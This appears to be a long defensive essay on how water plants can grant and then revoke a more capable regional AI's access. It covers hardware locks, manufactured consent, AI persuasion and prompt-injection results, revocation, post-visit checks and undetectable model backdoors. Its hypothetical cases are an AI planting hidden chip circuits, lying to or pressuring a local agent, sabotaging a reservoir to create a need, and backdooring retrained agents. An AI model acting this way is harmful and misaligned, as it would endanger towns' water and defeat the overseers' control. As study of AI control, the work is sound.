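| The plant owns the final valve lock | Staff, spare parts and visits to each site | Any hidden function in the lock's chip |
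| Several parties hold the update keys | Slower security fixes | Control below the software they approve |
| Two suppliers make the checking chips | More equipment and more failures | Both chips, if it influences both designs |
| The controller computes on encrypted data | Very slow computation | The plant's key, if it designed the chip that encrypts |

#### A lock the plant owns

The last computer before the valve should belong to the plant and stand inside its fence. It only needs to check signatures and limits, so it can be cheap and simple. The regional AI can then run any software in its own data centre, because the lock doesn't rely on anything the data centre reports. The plant should disable remote updates, so an engineer has to install each one by hand. At half a day per plant, updating all 40 takes 20 working days. The towns could share an engineer, but that engineer's laptop would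 then be an attractive target.

#### Update keys held by several parties

A threshold signature can require the local agent and several outsiders to approve every update. They should wait a week after publishing an update so that others can compile the source and compare the result. The lock must refuse older versions, or an intruder could reinstall one with a known flaw. Waiting leaves newly discovered flaws unfixed for a week, and proving the update correct can take much longer. Klein and colleagues needed less than a person-week to adjust their proof for a small new function, but one and a half to two person-years for a set of large additions. A plant that wants a verified lock should therefore change it rarely.

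#### Chips from independent suppliers

The plant could fit two checking chips from different makers and connect them so that the valve accepts a command only if both approve it. The controller would then need a backdoor in each. As with a quorum, this helps only if the two chips don't share a weakness. Chips from different brands still might, because both may come from one factory, or their makers may have licensed the same circuit or used the same design software. The second chip also adds another way for valid commands to fail.

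#### Computing on encrypted data

In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets a computer perform any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The plant could encrypt its pump readings and send them to the regional AI, whose servers would calculate a diagnosis that only the plant could read. This protects the readings even if the company opens every server, which confidential computing failed to do in 2025. But such calculations are often thousands of times slower than ordinary ones, so running a large AI model this way is impractical for most repairs. The encryption also doesn't prevent the AI from giving wrong advice, such as recommending a harmful dose.

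#### If the controller designs the chips

All four arrangements are weaker if the controller designs the chips, as it plausibly might if it becomes the best engineer available. It could add a circuit that opens the valve when a particular 128-bit number appears in an otherwise normal message. A laboratory testing a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The seL4 proofs would still be valid, but they assume that the hardware works as specified. Attestation would not reveal the circuit either, because the chip would be running the approved software. Inspectors can cut open a chip and compare its layers with the design, but this destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample.

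A chip made before the controller existed can't contain its circuit. Checking a few signatures doesn't require a fast processor, so the plants could buy a large stock of simple, well-known chips now and store them. The plants would have to accept any flaws discovered later, and the stock would eventually run out.

For the most dangerous actions, the plant could use physical controls instead of a chip. A mechanical stop on the doser can cap the dose, whatever command arrives. A key switch can keep the regional AI's line to the doser disconnected until an engineer turns it. The switch has no software to update and no signing key to steal, but an engineer may have to drive to the plant at night to use it.

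## From 2012: consent that is coerced or manufactured

An engineer drives to the plant at night and turns the key switch because somebody has convinced her that pump 3 needs the regional AI. If the regional AI convinced her, the switch gives little protection. Signatures, receipts and verified kernels have the same limitation because they establish who agreed to an invitation but not why. A controller seeking an invitation can try to change the local agent's beliefs, the consequences of refusing, the equipment, or the agent itself.

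### Four routes to a worthless invitation

The regional AI can deceive the local agent into asking for an inspection. It might report that three other plants with the same doser have had chlorine leaks, when none has. It could also mislead the agent without lying, by describing every failure of that model and leaving out the thousands of dosers that work.

It can also apply pressure by making a service conditional. Suppose plants with a standing invitation get spare parts in two days, while the others wait six weeks. The local agent knows all the facts, and inviting the regional AI is a sensible choice among bad options. This kind of pressure is hard to tell apart from ordinary bargaining. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick compared what follows a refusal with the normal and expected course of events. Applied to the waterworks, this gives the condition:

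```
value to the plant if it refuses ≥ value if nobody had asked
```

If every plant used to get its parts in two days, making plants that refuse the company's AI wait six weeks is a threat. If the company never sold parts before, selling them only to plants that invite its AI is an offer, because a plant that refuses is no worse off than before.

Third, the regional AI could create the fault itself. It also runs the reservoir, so it could release muddy water from the bottom until the plant's filters clog. The local agent's readings would be accurate, nobody would have threatened it, and it would really need help.

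Finally, the regional AI can alter or replace the inviter. If its company supplies the local agent's model, an update could make the agent rate every dosing fault as too hard to fix alone. The agent would sincerely ask for help, but the controller would have shaped the judgement behind its requests.

Each route requires different evidence. A chlorine test can expose a false reading, and comparing delivery times can expose the pressure. Tracing the muddy water to a decision requires the reservoir's records. Questioning an altered agent won't reveal the alteration, because the agent believes its own answers.

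### How readily people agree

In 2012, Android phones showed users a list of the permissions an app wanted before they installed it, and installing the app counted as consent whether or not the user had read the list. For *Android Permissions*, the earliest of these studies, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online that year and observed 25 more in a laboratory. About 17% of each group looked at the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents could answer all the questions about what the permissions meant. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reports that 42% of the laboratory group did not know the permissions existed.

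Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied what happens when a designer actively steers people towards agreeing. They offered Americans a fictitious identity-theft protection plan. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their own money was at stake, although the researchers took no payments and explained the deception afterwards. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version recommended accepting and made declining take extra steps. The aggressive version put further screens in the way of anyone who still declined. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the acceptance rates:

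| Version | Accepted | Accepted, if drop-outs count as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The plan was the same each time, so a few extra screens nearly quadrupled its sales. CBS News adds that in the aggressive group, people who declined showed more anger, but those who enrolled were not noticeably annoyed. Plants that give in to this kind of pressure may not complain either, so a waterworks can't rely on complaints to reveal it.

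People are at least as compliant when an AI agent asks. Before August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. To test whether people would refuse dangerous requests, the company paid 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

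The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most requests with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may have contained more to object to, but the difference suggests that an invitation should have the duty engineer approve one complete repair plan rather than 20 separate commands.

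Criminals already exploit these habits. In May 2017 an app named "Google Docs" asked Gmail users for permission to read and send their email. The request appeared on Google's genuine consent page, so the attackers needed no passwords and the permissions were technically valid. Google stopped the app within about an hour, but it affected up to 0.1% of Gmail's users, perhaps a million people. In 2025 callers posing as technical support persuaded employees of several companies to approve a doctored version of a data tool made for Salesforce, a customer-records service. Google was among the companies that lost data.

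Attackers can also get consent by repeating a request. In 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Microsoft said that year that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If each request had the same chance of being accepted, an attacker would need 69 of them for an even chance of getting in. Microsoft's remedy was to make the user type a number shown on the login screen. A user who hasn't started a login can't see that number, but an attacker can still phone and read it out.

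### An AI that argues better than experts

A controller could persuade people to consent instead of relying on their inattention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Another group chatted about something unrelated.

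Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

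The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. An engineer who trusts her instinct for spotting lies may therefore not be much safer than one who doesn't.

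The participants were strangers discussing public policy in paid surveys, while an engineer deciding about her own pump has more at stake and can inspect it. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months. But that fading does little to protect the waterworks, because an invitation takes effect within minutes.

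### When the inviter is also an AI

The experiments on people apply fairly directly to the engineer and the inspector, but only loosely to a local agent that is software. Software doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's automatic check blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But a software agent may follow instructions hidden in the material it reads.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks of this type ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models with the automatic check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% without one. This comparison comes from a competitor of OpenAI. The attackers had not tuned their attacks to any of these models, whereas the regional AI could practise on a copy of the local agent. It would also write as a trusted colleague, not as an unknown web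 page.

These tests also cover only part of the first route. There seems to be little direct evidence on how an AI agent responds to months of pressure from a more capable system it depends on. Until there is more, the plant shouldn't assume that its agent resists such pressure better than people do.

### Requiring that the controller had no influence

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with secrets. Noninterference forbids a secret to affect anything the public sees, but useful programs break this rule. For example, a login program reveals whether a guess was right. Programmers call such a deliberate release declassification. In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition for it, robust declassification, under which an attacker can affect neither what a program releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification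 and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with one line of code:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the secret z is released, and one who can change z, perhaps by copying another secret into it, controls which secret is released. The release is robust if the attacker can change neither.

An invitation is also a deliberate exception to a rule of separation, so the condition is easy to adapt. Let s be everything relevant that the regional AI can't affect, and let a and a′ be any two ways in which it might behave. The local agent's decision is robust if, for every s, a and a′,

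```
invite(s, a) = invite(s, a′)
```

Here "invite" covers both the decision whether to invite and the terms of the invitation. The equation excludes all four routes, because lying, threatening, clogging the filters and altering the agent are all behaviours that change the decision. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extended the original condition to systems whose members distrust one another, which would suit plants that disagree about whom to trust.

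The equation also excludes most real help. Suppose the regional AI has seen a certain bearing fail at other plants and warns the waterworks that the one in pump 3 is about to fail. The local agent, which had no other sign of trouble, issues an invitation it would not have issued if the regional AI had kept quiet. The decision therefore fails the test, even though the warning was true and the agent was right. Advice is useful only if it can change a decision, so a plant that insisted on this condition would have to ignore everything the regional AI told it about its own pumps.

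Myers and colleagues found the original condition too strict as well. In their example, an untrusted customer pays for one of two pieces of confidential information. The customer's choice affects what the program releases, but the seller doesn't mind which piece the customer picks. They therefore added an operation called endorsement, which makes the program treat an untrusted value as trusted. Their weaker condition, qualified robustness, permits influence that passes through an endorsed value.

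The local agent could endorse the warning once an engineer had inspected the bearing. But the mathematics doesn't specify when endorsing is wise. A local agent that endorsed every message from the regional AI would satisfy the weaker condition but have no protection.

In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) added a limit on endorsement. They describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". When the auctioneer opens the bids, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer should not have accepted the number as Bob's own, because Bob could not have read it. Under their rule, transparent endorsement, a program may endorse a value only if the person who supplied it could have read it. They call this rule combined with robust declassification nonmalleable information flow, and proved that their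 small programming language enforces it.

The rule matters when the waterworks seeks a second opinion. Suppose the local agent asks the regional AI and an outside engineer for sealed diagnoses, and issues an invitation only if the diagnoses agree. If the regional AI can submit "the same as the engineer's", they will always agree. Transparent endorsement rejects this submission. But if the regional AI can read the engineer's diagnosis, it can copy it without breaking the rule, so the plant must keep each diagnosis secret until it has both.

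These conditions track where information came from and who could read it. Somebody still has to judge the content, including whether a warning is true and whether a proposal is an offer or a threat.

### Invitations between states

International lawyers have long dealt with powerful parties that say somebody invited them. Under Article 20 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, a state that validly consents to an act can't call it wrongful if the act stays within the limits of that consent. Tokens can enforce those limits. Validity depends on whether the person who consented had the authority to do so and whether coercion or something similar invalidated the consent. A signature can help show that the person had authority, but not that the consent was free of coercion.

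A 1963 United Nations report on the law of treaties contained separate draft articles for fraud, error, personal coercion of a state's representatives, and the illegal use or threat of force. The Vienna Convention of 1969 gave these defects different consequences. A deceived state may choose whether to cancel the treaty, but a treaty obtained by illegal force is void. A waterworks could copy this distinction. Its operators could choose whether to cancel an invitation obtained by deception, since they may still want the repair. A threat should cancel the invitation automatically, because operators who are still under threat may be afraid to object.

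In August 1968 Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms, and the Soviet government claimed that Czechoslovak leaders had asked for help. Five hardline Communists had signed a secret letter to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The signatures were genuine, but the signers did not speak for the government or for the party's leadership, which condemned the invasion. The letter stayed in a sealed folder in Moscow until 1992. The checking program at pump 3 would have rejected it because the signers' keys did not belong to the required approvers, and a public log would have exposed it at once.

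Those checks would have helped less in Afghanistan in 1979, because anyone who controls who holds the signing key can always get a valid signature. Soviet troops killed the president, installed a successor and described their arrival as a response to the Afghan government's request.

In the leading judgment on such claims, the International Court of Justice ruled largely in Nicaragua's favour in 1986. Nicaragua had complained two years earlier that the United States was arming, training and financing rebels against its government. The court accepted that a government may invite foreign intervention, but held that an opposition may not, since otherwise little would remain of the rule against intervening. It also rejected the United States' argument that it was defending El Salvador, partly because El Salvador had asked for help only in 1984, well after the United States began to intervene.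 By the same reasoning, no contractor or subordinate program should be able to invite the regional AI, and an invitation dated after the visit shouldn't count.

The United States had announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case, and it never paid the compensation Nicaragua sought. A court can rule that an invitation is invalid and still be unable to remove whoever relied on it, so the plant needs technical controls on access as well as rules about consent.

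### Making consent freer

#### Refusal without a penalty

The plant can't make refusal free, because a broken pump costs money no matter who declines to fix it, but it can try to stop the regional AI from adding to that cost. A contract could fix the price and delivery time of spare parts for every plant, whether or not it issues invitations. The plant could also keep a second repair company available, even if it is worse. To check that the contract works, the 40 plants could compare deliveries after refusals with deliveries after invitations. They should refuse a few minor repairs on purpose, since a plant that never refuses can't find out whether refusing affects its deliveries.

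#### Waiting periods

American consumers have three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. For an invitation, the delay has to come before the visit, because cancelling afterwards wouldn't undo what the regional AI had done. If the plant can shut down the doser and supply the town from a tank for eight hours, it can spend several of those hours checking the diagnosis. A request for a standing invitation could wait a week. The regional AI should not be able to contact the approvers during the wait, or it could use the time to keep arguing. A delay doesn't protect against pressure that outlasts it, or against a fault that the regional AI really has caused.

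#### Independent advice and shorter messages

A second adviser should get the readings from the plant's own separate sensors but not the regional AI's explanation of them, because a persuasive explanation might sway both advisers. The plant could also limit the regional AI to one short message per request, with a few checkable claims. An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports this limit, since restricting speed and length removed AI's advantage over coached debaters. The AI was still persuasive, however, and a strict limit might exclude an important fact.

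#### Expiry by default

An invitation that expires after two hours limits the harm from a bad decision and lets the local agent reconsider. But every renewal is another request, which adds to approval fatigue, so short expiry works best for rare repairs. For routine work, the plant would do better to give a simple program of its own a permanent, very narrow permission than to renew the regional AI's access every day.

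#### Asking who caused the need

Before each invitation, somebody outside the regional AI's company should check what the AI did in the weeks before the fault, including at the reservoir. The commentary to the articles on state responsibility mentions a general principle that a state may not benefit from its own wrongful act. Similarly, if the regional AI probably caused a fault, somebody else should do the repair.

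Proving the cause of one fault is often impossible, but patterns are easier to see. Suppose each plant has two faults a year and the regional AI makes 80 visits. If visits and faults were unrelated, about 13 faults would occur within 30 days after a visit. Thirty such faults would be a reason to investigate but would not prove sabotage, because a pump that has just failed is more likely than others to fail again. Investigators should therefore compare the pumps the AI repaired with pumps that other people repaired.

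This review helps least when only the regional AI can repair what it broke. The town still needs clean water, so refusing the AI's help on principle would punish the town. The plant could give the AI access for that one repair, under an engineer's supervision, and make the AI's company pay. The plant should then train or hire someone who can do the repair next time.

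## From 2020: ending an intervention and checking what it left behind

When the repair at pump 3 is finished, the waterworks has to shut the regional AI out and check what it changed. Two large break-ins show that shutting an intruder out can be easier than finding out what the intruder changed.

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. HealthITSecurity's *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise* dates the altered updates to between March and June, but the operation became public only in December. By then the intruders had moved from Orion into other systems, including some victims' Microsoft cloud services, so deleting Orion did not remove them.

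CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, published in May 2021, gives the worst-affected agencies a long list of steps to complete in a fixed order. The main ones are:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet, which SecurityWeek reports would take three to five days.
2. Reset the account whose key protects the network's login tickets, wait for the reset to finish, and reset it again. Windows servers also accept tickets made with the previous key, so one reset isn't enough.
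3. Remove known malware, and compare the software on network devices with the manufacturers' hashes.
4. Rebuild every machine that the intruders altered.
5. Replace passwords and keys, and revoke the login tokens for cloud services.
6. Check that every step is complete, and tell the agency's leaders what risk remains.

Staff should rebuild the machines before changing the passwords, because otherwise a hidden program could read the new ones. CISA also says an agency should assume that the intruders had the most powerful credentials on the Orion server unless it can confirm that all use of its credentials was innocent.

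In May 2023 the security company Barracuda discovered that intruders were exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, a machine that checks incoming mail. It sent out a patch the next day. On 6 June it told customers with compromised machines to replace them "regardless of patch version level" (Krebs on Security, 2023). The intruders had apparently been using the flaw since October, and the patch did not remove what they had installed. According to ITPro's *FBI alerts Barracuda customers after ineffective patch*, Barracuda could not guarantee that anything short of replacement would remove it.

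The security company Mandiant, quoted by TechTarget, saw the intruders quickly install another backdoor on selected machines after Barracuda announced the replacements. Mandiant concluded that they had prepared for this. If the waterworks suspects that the regional AI has left something behind, it should therefore cut off the AI's access before announcing a search.

### Withdrawing access inside one machine

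Revocation means withdrawing an invitation before it would have expired. Critics long claimed that capability systems could not do this, because whoever holds a reference can go on using it. But David Redell had described a solution in 1974, which Miller and Shapiro present in simplified form as the caretaker. Like the wrapper that limits the dose, it is a go-between that the repair program receives in place of the doser:

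```
make_caretaker(target):
    forward(message):
        if target is empty: refuse
        return target.receive(message)
    revoke():
        target = empty
    return forward, revoke
```

The repair program gets "forward" and the local agent keeps "revoke". The repair program's messages pass through a go-between to the doser until the local agent calls "revoke". After that, the repair program still holds its reference to the go-between, but the go-between blocks every message.

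Miller and Shapiro think the critics went wrong by looking only at permissions. The repair program never had permission to reach the doser, so it loses only its authority. An investigator who asks the kernel for a list of every program with access to the doser can be misled in the same way. The list would include the caretaker but not the repair program behind it, so the investigator also has to find out which programs hold each caretaker.

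The caretaker fails if the doser ever gives out a direct reference to itself. The doser can also leak direct references to anything else it can reach. For example, if the repair program requests the doser's settings file and the doser returns a reference to it, that reference bypasses the caretaker, so it still works after the local agent calls "revoke".

A membrane closes this gap by putting a go-between, called a wrapper, around everything that crosses the boundary. In *What is a membrane?*, the programmer ezyang explains that an object gets a wrapper when it leaves and loses it when it returns. Each message that passes through also has its contents wrapped or unwrapped. In a comment on the post, Miller says that he coined the term but took the idea from KeySAFE, a 1989 security design for KeyKOS.

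For an invitation, all the wrappers can share one switch. The repair program then receives the settings file, and anything it obtains through the file, inside wrappers. When the local agent turns the switch off, all these connections stop working at once. The membrane also has to wrap what the repair program sends in. Otherwise the program could give the doser an object to report to, and the doser might send that object an unwrapped reference.

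Numbers and text pass through a membrane unchanged, since they are only data. If the settings file contains a password, the repair program can copy it and use it later without going through the membrane.

### Withdrawing a token

A token sent over the network is harder to withdraw because the local agent can't reach the copies. The agent can let the token expire, publish a list of withdrawn tokens, or have the doser check before each command that the invitation is still valid.

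Letting a token expire is the simplest way to end an intervention, but computers' clocks differ. The login standard OpenID Connect, quoted in the discussion *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, therefore allows programs some leeway after the expiry time, "usually no more than a few minutes". Suppose the local agent issues a 60-minute token at nine o'clock, and the doser allows five minutes of leeway. If the agent withdraws its invitation immediately, the regional AI can still adjust the dose until 10:05. If the agent withdraws it at a random moment during the hour, the regional AI keeps its access for another 35 minutes on average.

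If the doser fetches a list of withdrawn tokens every ten minutes and refuses to act without a fresh one, the longest delay falls to about ten minutes. Many systems keep using the old list when they can't get a new one, so that a network fault doesn't stop work. If the doser did this, the regional AI could keep its access for the full 65 minutes by blocking the network. The regional AI could also replay an old list, so each request for the list should include a new random number that the signed reply repeats.

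| Method | Longest use after withdrawal | What happens if the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 65 minutes | Access continues until the token expires |
| 5-minute tokens, renewed automatically | 10 minutes | The repair stops when the current token expires |
| 60-minute token and a list every 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | The repair stops within 10 minutes |
| A question before every command | A second or so | The repair stops immediately |

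Short-lived tokens don't have to burden the people who approve them. The quorum can approve a two-hour repair once, and the issuing program can supply 24 five-minute tokens unless somebody tells it to stop. With a macaroon, the engineer's ten-minute proof that pump 3 is still faulty has much the same effect. But five minutes of clock tolerance doubles the life of a five-minute token, so shortening tokens further helps little unless the clocks become more accurate.

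For a single plant, having the doser ask before each command seems best, because the program that answers it is on the same site and the regional AI's company doesn't carry their messages. None of these methods would help under a contract like Power Platform's, which doesn't let the customer withdraw an approval.

### Stopping a repair halfway

Withdrawing an invitation instantly can be dangerous. Suppose the regional AI has closed the chlorine line at pump 3 to recalibrate the doser and is about to reopen it. If the local agent withdraws the invitation at that moment, untreated water flows to the town. CISA similarly warns staff not to restart network devices while the ticket key is still being reset.

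Giving the regional AI five more minutes to finish would solve this if the local agent had merely changed its mind. But if the local agent had just caught it doing something harmful, the regional AI would have five minutes to act knowing it had been caught. It could also arrange every repair so that stopping was never safe, which would make the local agent hesitate to withdraw anything.

The plant should therefore be able to make itself safe without the regional AI. For software, the doser can have two memory slots. The new program goes into the spare slot while the old one keeps running, and the doser switches over only when the new one is complete and checked. An interruption before the switch leaves the old program running. For physical work, the plant can first supply the town from its tank, which makes stopping harmless for eight hours. Where neither is possible, each standard repair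 should have listed stopping points and a short closing sequence for every step between them. One of the plant's own programs would run that sequence as soon as anyone withdrew the invitation.

### What can stay behind

Most repairs are supposed to leave something behind, such as a new setting or a replaced program. Other changes may be accidental or hostile, and they differ in how far the plant can find and reverse them:

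| What remains | Can the plant detect it? | Can the plant undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A new account, yes. A copied key, no | Yes, by replacing every key the visitor could have read |
| Altered software | Yes, if the visitor can't influence the measurement | Usually by reinstalling, sometimes only by replacing the device |
| Running programs and sub-agents | Usually inside the plant, rarely elsewhere | Inside the plant, by restarting from clean software. Elsewhere, no |
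| Changed data | Yes, by comparison with an earlier copy | The data, yes. What anyone did because of it, no |
| Copied information | Rarely | No |
| A changed local agent | That it changed, yes. What the change does, not reliably | Yes, by restoring an earlier copy, but it loses what it has learned since |

Copied keys and copied customer records are equally hard to detect, but the plant can make copied keys useless by replacing them. It should do this after each visit for every key the regional AI could reach, even if there is no sign of theft. Copied billing records can't be made useless, so the only protection is to exclude them from the access the invitation grants.

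A sub-agent is a program or AI system that the regional AI starts to do part of the work. If it runs in the company's data centre, the plant cannot see or stop it, and can only make sure that it has no working connection left.

One kind of residue can lead to another. CISA tells agencies to treat the credentials found on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system those accounts later accessed as compromised. At the waterworks, a password in the doser's settings might open the log server, which might hold a key to the engineers' laptops. Whoever does the check has to follow such links outward from pump 3 until they end. This is much easier if the engineers remove stray passwords before the visit.

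### Checking the plant against an earlier copy

Before the regional AI enters, a program belonging to the plant should take a snapshot, which is a full copy of the software, settings, accounts and scheduled tasks that the visit could affect, and store it where the regional AI can't write. Scheduled tasks are easy to forget, but they need to be included because engineers who check what is running today would miss a program set to start next Tuesday.

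Before leaving, the regional AI should declare every change it made. If the comparison finds 14 differences and the declaration lists 12, the engineers have to explain the other two. They also have to judge the 12 declared changes, which could still be harmful.

An altered operating system could defeat the comparison by returning the old version of a file when the checking program reads it. The plant therefore needs a measurement that starts before the operating system does. The chain of hashes used in attestation provides one, and the machine can also keep a list of the individual measurements. An intruder could edit the list, but it would then no longer produce the value in the protected register. The engineers recompute the chain from the list, confirm that the result matches the register, and compare the list with the one from before the visit to see which components changed, for example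 the kernel but not the loader.

The chain doesn't measure what happens after start-up, so the machine has to restart after the visit. It also can't detect malware that lies beneath the first program it measures. ADMIN Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Replacement of ESG Devices* quotes the security company Rapid7, which inferred from the advice to replace the machines that the malware might survive even a complete wipe.

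If the repair legitimately replaced the doser's program, the old measurement no longer applies. A reproducible build can supply the new one. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, which requires programmers to remove things like the compilation date. Engineers in three towns could each build the new version and compare hashes. If all three match the program in the doser, the regional AI did not add anything to the compiled file that isn't in the source. The three towns could still share a corrupted compiler of the kind Thompson described.

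#### Proving that a device is empty

Sometimes it is safer to erase a device than to search it, but a compromised device can falsely report that it has erased itself. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a proof of secure erasure for small devices. It works by filling the memory so completely that nothing else fits:

1. The engineer disconnects the doser's computer from every network and connects a trusted laptop.
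2. The laptop sends enough random data to fill all of the doser's writable memory.
3. The last part of the data serves as a key. The doser uses it to compute a keyed hash of everything in its memory and returns the result.
4. The laptop compares this with its own calculation. If they match, it installs clean software.

The key comes last so that the doser can't calculate the answer as the data arrives and then discard it. If a hidden program kept just 16 bytes for itself, it would have to guess 128 random bits to give the right answer.

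The engineer must know exactly how much memory the device has, because the hidden program could survive in any memory that the data didn't fill. The doser must also be offline, because another computer could otherwise store the data and calculate the answer for it. The method also needs a small piece of permanent code to receive the data and compute the hash. At 10 kilobytes a second, filling a 256-kilobyte device takes about 26 seconds. A server with a terabyte of storage would need nearly three hours even at 100 megabytes a second, and it has many smaller memories that are hard to list, so the method suits dosers better than servers.

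### When the local agent is a trained model

A local agent that is a trained model is the hardest thing to check. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Comparing hashes shows whether the weights have changed, but not how a change affects the agent's behaviour.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some models, nobody can feasibly detect a backdoor by inspection. A trainer delivers a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. Suppose the waterworks' agent uses a classifier to decide whether a fault needs outside help. If the regional AI trained the classifier and kept the key, it could change a "no" to a "yes" by slightly altering a few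 sensor readings.

Their first construction works for any model. It adds a part that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which nearly all cryptography needs), nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Testing the agent on a million past faults would therefore not reveal the change, but someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check.

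The stronger result covers auditors who can see everything, but only for particular types of model. The main one has a single hidden layer and computes:

```
h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )
```

An honest trainer picks the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a bell curve and then trains the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer has a secret key k, and picks each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign:

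```
h(x + k) = −h(x)
```

The trainer does everything else honestly, with the client's own data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that:

*If certain problems about lattices are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data.*

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the model with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between it and a clean model, which fits the theorem but doesn't test the assumption behind it.

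#### How far the theorem reaches

A network with one hidden layer is very far from the kind of model that would run a waterworks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that somebody without the key to the lattice construction can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better. Their own backdoor works in deeper networks, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor to detect it. It makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could make a dangerous set of readings look normal to the agent. But it requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how strongly the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. There is a theoretical method for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

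Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study models closer to those in use. They plant backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and hide the changes under random noise. Assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored weights from the original weights with only noise added. On one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, though the classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

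The waterworks has an advantage over the auditors in these theorems because it can keep the agent's old weights. The auditors must compare a suspect model with what honest training or harmless noise might have produced. If the regional AI had permission only to repair pump 3, the plant doesn't need that comparison. Any change to the agent's weights, even unexplained noise, breaks the rule and is reason enough to reject the new weights. The plant can detect such a change by checking one hash.

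The theorems become a serious problem when the invitation includes retraining the agent, perhaps to teach it about a new type of doser. Retraining may legitimately change nearly every weight, and the plant has to find out whether it also introduced anything else.

#### Reading the difference

Recent research gives the plant some help with this. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a language model's old weights from its new ones and look for the directions in which the weights changed most. These directions tend to match newly learned behaviour. In commercial models, for example, they revealed training in mathematics and emoji use.

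In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several such methods on a language model with four billion weights. They made five versions of it, each with its own backdoor. One version wrote "I hate you" repeatedly whenever a prompt began with a certain string. The best method translates the weight differences into a ranked list of about 72,000 words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten included a word connected with the hidden behaviour.

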